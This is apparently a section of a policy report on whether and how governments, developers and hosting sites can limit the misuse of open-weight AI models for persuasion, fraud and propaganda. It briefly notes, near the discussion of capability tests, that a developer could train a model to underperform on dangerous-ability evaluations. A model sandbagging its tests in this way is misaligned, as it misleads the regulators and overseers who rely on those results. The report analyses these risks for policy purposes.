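By August 2026, the administration had introduced a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt. The exemption followed an industry campaign against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had proposed because they believed Chinese companies were training on the outputs of American closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to excuse developers of open models from reducing the risks. That seems right as far as timing goes, since review before release is more important for an open model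 than for a closed one, which the developer can still fix if a problem is found a month later.

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, technical defences at American companies and support for domestic rivals. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures may change which models government departments use, but they will not change much for scam compounds, which do not depend on federal contracts.

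### The bills before Congress

Three broader bills were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The paper's comparison of the bills mentions no separate rules for open weights.

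A power to block release would affect open models most, because the government would have only one chance to use it, before the weights are released. The SAFE AI Act's timing is a weakness, because most of its measures, apart from emergency orders, would start 18 months after it became law. Open models usually trail closed ones by only three to twelve months.

None of this is likely to reach a small persuasive model. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan's office, says the bill would cover developers above certain levels of compute, revenue and spending. The regulator could raise those levels to target developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. A person fine-tuning an 8B model at home would fall far below all three.

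The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. How this would apply to fraud is unclear, because the fraudster intends the phishing email but the developer does not, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts. If developers were liable for whatever other people did with a published model, few would publish one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite, a legal safe harbour for open weights.

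### Chinese rules

China's binding rules apply to services. Since 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In a sense, China already regulates persuasive ability, though its concern is what Chinese users might read. Companies must also label AI-generated content. These rules do little to protect people contacted by someone outside China who runs a downloaded copy of Qwen, because that person is not using a service in China.

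Open-weight models are covered mainly by guidance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes advice from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, that developers and open-source communities agree on common rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. A list of prohibited uses guides honest companies and may help a hosting site justify removing a model, but it has no effect on someone who intends to violate it.

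China could do more than any other country to restrict the best open models, since their developers are under its jurisdiction. It has little obvious reason to do so, because open release has made Chinese models the usual starting point for developers around the world, and any resulting fraud and propaganda would mostly happen elsewhere.

### What companies have promised to test

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 version removed it, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse. The ban and the investigations depend on OpenAI being able to see how people use its models, and it cannot see how they use gpt-oss, the open-weight models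 it released four months later.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a warning level for models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The DeepMind study with 10,101 participants shows how Google might measure this. But Google designed the framework's warning levels for its most advanced models, and a small open-weight Gemma model is unlikely to reach one.

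Developers of open models rarely seem to test persuasion before release, and no developer of a leading open model appears to have first published an experiment on how the model affects people's opinions. OpenAI's worst-case test, which trained gpt-oss to be harmful, covered biology and cybersecurity. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 mainly because of cybersecurity. Companies do sometimes hold weights back. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, in a passage about Meta, quotes a judgement that one model had reached a "high risk" threshold and was "not suitable for open sourcing".

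Cost is a poor reason for a developer not to test how persuasive a model is. Detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 390 people for each, by the earlier sample-size calculation. Paying these 780 or so participants £12 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost about £2,300. Detecting a 1-point difference would cost £21,000, which is still very little compared with the cost of training a large model. Testing what an outsider could achieve with fine-tuning or a reward model would be harder, because the developer would need records of successful persuasion. A body such as AISI that already has such records could help.

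### A framework for open weights

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, is the most developed attempt to adapt such policies to open release, but it has no legal force. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, a company whose releases it would govern.

Tse and colleagues mainly propose that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They ask developers to consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after someone modifies it, and how well society could cope. The third differs most from normal practice. Developers can test a closed model as customers will use it, but for an open model they have to test the worst version that a well-resourced outsider could build.

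The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits or stages the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers or offering the model as a service first.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

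The framework sets separate red lines for certain risks, including large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It takes these red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. In tests that the laboratory reported in July 2025, most models landed in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory's thresholds may have changed since, but if developers had applied that result strictly, they would have had to stage the release of many open models now in use.

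In practice, developers would have plenty of room to avoid this, because they make the final decision themselves and it is a "holistic judgment" with no formula for weighing the four considerations. The framework also covers only models close to the frontier, to avoid creating friction for the rest of the open ecosystem. That makes sense for cyberattacks, where ability seems to depend heavily on having a very strong model, but it leaves out the 8B model that matched GPT-4o at persuasion.

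Tse and colleagues explain why small-scale users matter. They divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources similar to those of the model's developer. Only the last two groups can make the most difficult modifications, but ordinary users can download the modified models.

### Applying the marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is only the harm that a release adds. Suppose 1,000 scam groups adopt a new open-weight model. If 950 of them could have got equally useful text from ChatGPT or last year's Qwen, blocking the release would hinder only 50. Those 50 might still do a lot of damage, but a regulator who counted all 1,000 would overstate the benefit of blocking the release by a factor of 20.

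Supporters of restriction can point out that the baseline is changing. Some closed models have become much less willing to argue for violence, and developers may get better at spotting accounts that run scams. Each improvement makes models without such controls more valuable to the people these controls block. For example, Dougan began hosting his own model for his propaganda sites after losing access to Western models. Risk can also build up over successive releases, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total risk.

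The argument for openness starts from the same comparison. In 2024 and 2025, closed models readily wrote political messages, phishing emails and arguments for conspiracy theories, and scammers in Southeast Asia chose ChatGPT. CopyCop used its server to produce more articles but gained few extra readers. On this evidence, one more open model adds little to propaganda, and probably not much to fraud while closed models remain so easy to use. There is too little evidence to judge the effect on radicalisation.

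Open weights also have benefits. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) argues that they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede open-weight models the greatest potential threat to America's lead. Both arguments concern national advantage, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome. A less partisan benefit is that open weights help researchers study persuasion. Researchers could measure how persuasiveness grows with training compute only because they could download ten models and fine-tune them all in the same way. Open models also prevent a few companies from controlling every chatbot people rely on, which matters if one of those companies decides to slant its chatbot's answers.

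The two sides partly disagree about which baseline is fair, but legislatures can no longer choose a world without open models. They can only decide about the next release, and for persuasion they have to compare it with millions of existing copies of models that already write well.

### Why restriction is difficult

A developer can never take back an open release, which is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear. Waiting is less useful if a competitor is about to release a similar model. A regulator also has to decide before most of the evidence exists, because people can only use a new model for fraud and propaganda once they have it. Some risks appear even later. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024, and the experiment that made it as persuasive as GPT-4o appeared the following year, without any new release by Meta.

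The availability of foreign models weakens any national rule. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* reports that DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, most users would immediately have good Chinese substitutes. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to work when developers on every continent share and adapt models. Khawam is less pessimistic and thinks export controls can still reduce risk at the right chokepoints. An obvious chokepoint is the stage before publication, when a company still holds the only copy of the weights, but a government can use it only with companies it has power over.

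People who modify models are even harder to regulate than the companies that release them. They can publish under a false name from any country, and if they lose an account they can soon return with another. Countries could in principle ban possession of certain weights, as some do with terrorist manuals. To enforce the ban, police would have to search private computers for files that millions of people downloaded legally.

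Small models are hard to regulate by compute, because a threshold low enough to include the 8B model would also include many ordinary models. Puri suggests testing models for dangerous abilities such as persuasion and deception instead. Test results would be a better guide to risk, but the regulator would need enough expertise to keep the tests up to date, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The tests also wouldn't cover modifications made after testing.

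### Staged release and hosting sites

Some of these obstacles matter less if a government aims to slow misuse and make it more expensive rather than prevent it. Staged release is the mildest option. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to customers, and published the weights last. The delay clearly helps in cybersecurity, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their software. They cannot fix people's susceptibility to a good argument in the same way. But a developer could still use the delay to run the experiments that open-model developers now skip, and banks and social media companies could use it to learn what the new model's scams look like.

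Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope as the natural place to check users' identities and watch for misuse once a developer has published a model's weights. A site could act against the few accounts that publish more than half of the repackaged copies. It could also require anyone who uploads an altered model to name the original and keep its restrictions, which re-uploaded versions often lose.

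Identity checks on everyone who downloads a model would be much less attractive because they would burden a very large number of harmless users, drive some of them to sites with no checks, and stop working once one verified person shared the file. Rules against models advertised for fraud or extremism would be less burdensome and would catch the people who are most open about their purpose. Neither measure would affect a careful criminal using an ordinary model.

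### Platforms, banks and telecom firms

A scammer has to reach a victim and receive the money, and both steps usually involve a company that a government can regulate. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This gives banks a strong reason to question unusual payments and to close the accounts that collect stolen money. The rule applies whether the victim was talking to a person, ChatGPT or a modified 8B model. It does not cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, which romance-baiting victims often send.

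Singapore has extended responsibility to telecom firms. Organisations that send texts under a name must register that name, and phones label messages from unregistered names as likely scams. Since December 2024, a telecom firm that neglects its duties may have to compensate victims of certain phishing scams if the victim's bank has met its own duties. These rules exclude cases in which victims knowingly made the payment, so they offer little to someone who sends money because of a chatbot romance scam. Puri cautions more generally that many firms lack the money and staff to defend themselves well, even where good defences exist.

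Propaganda also has to pass through companies to reach its audience. EU law requires the largest social media platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and they can restrict networks of fake accounts without knowing which model wrote the posts. Platforms might make mistakes or remove legitimate opinions, a risk that is much smaller when a bank delays a payment. Still, CopyCop depended on influencers, so disrupting its distribution would probably have hurt it more than taking away its model.

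These controls are weakest against radicalisation. Someone who talks every night to a model on their own laptop does not need a bank, a phone company or a social network, so companies may see nothing unusual until that person tries to buy a weapon. Family, friends and teachers are more likely to notice, but rules about model weights will not help them do so.
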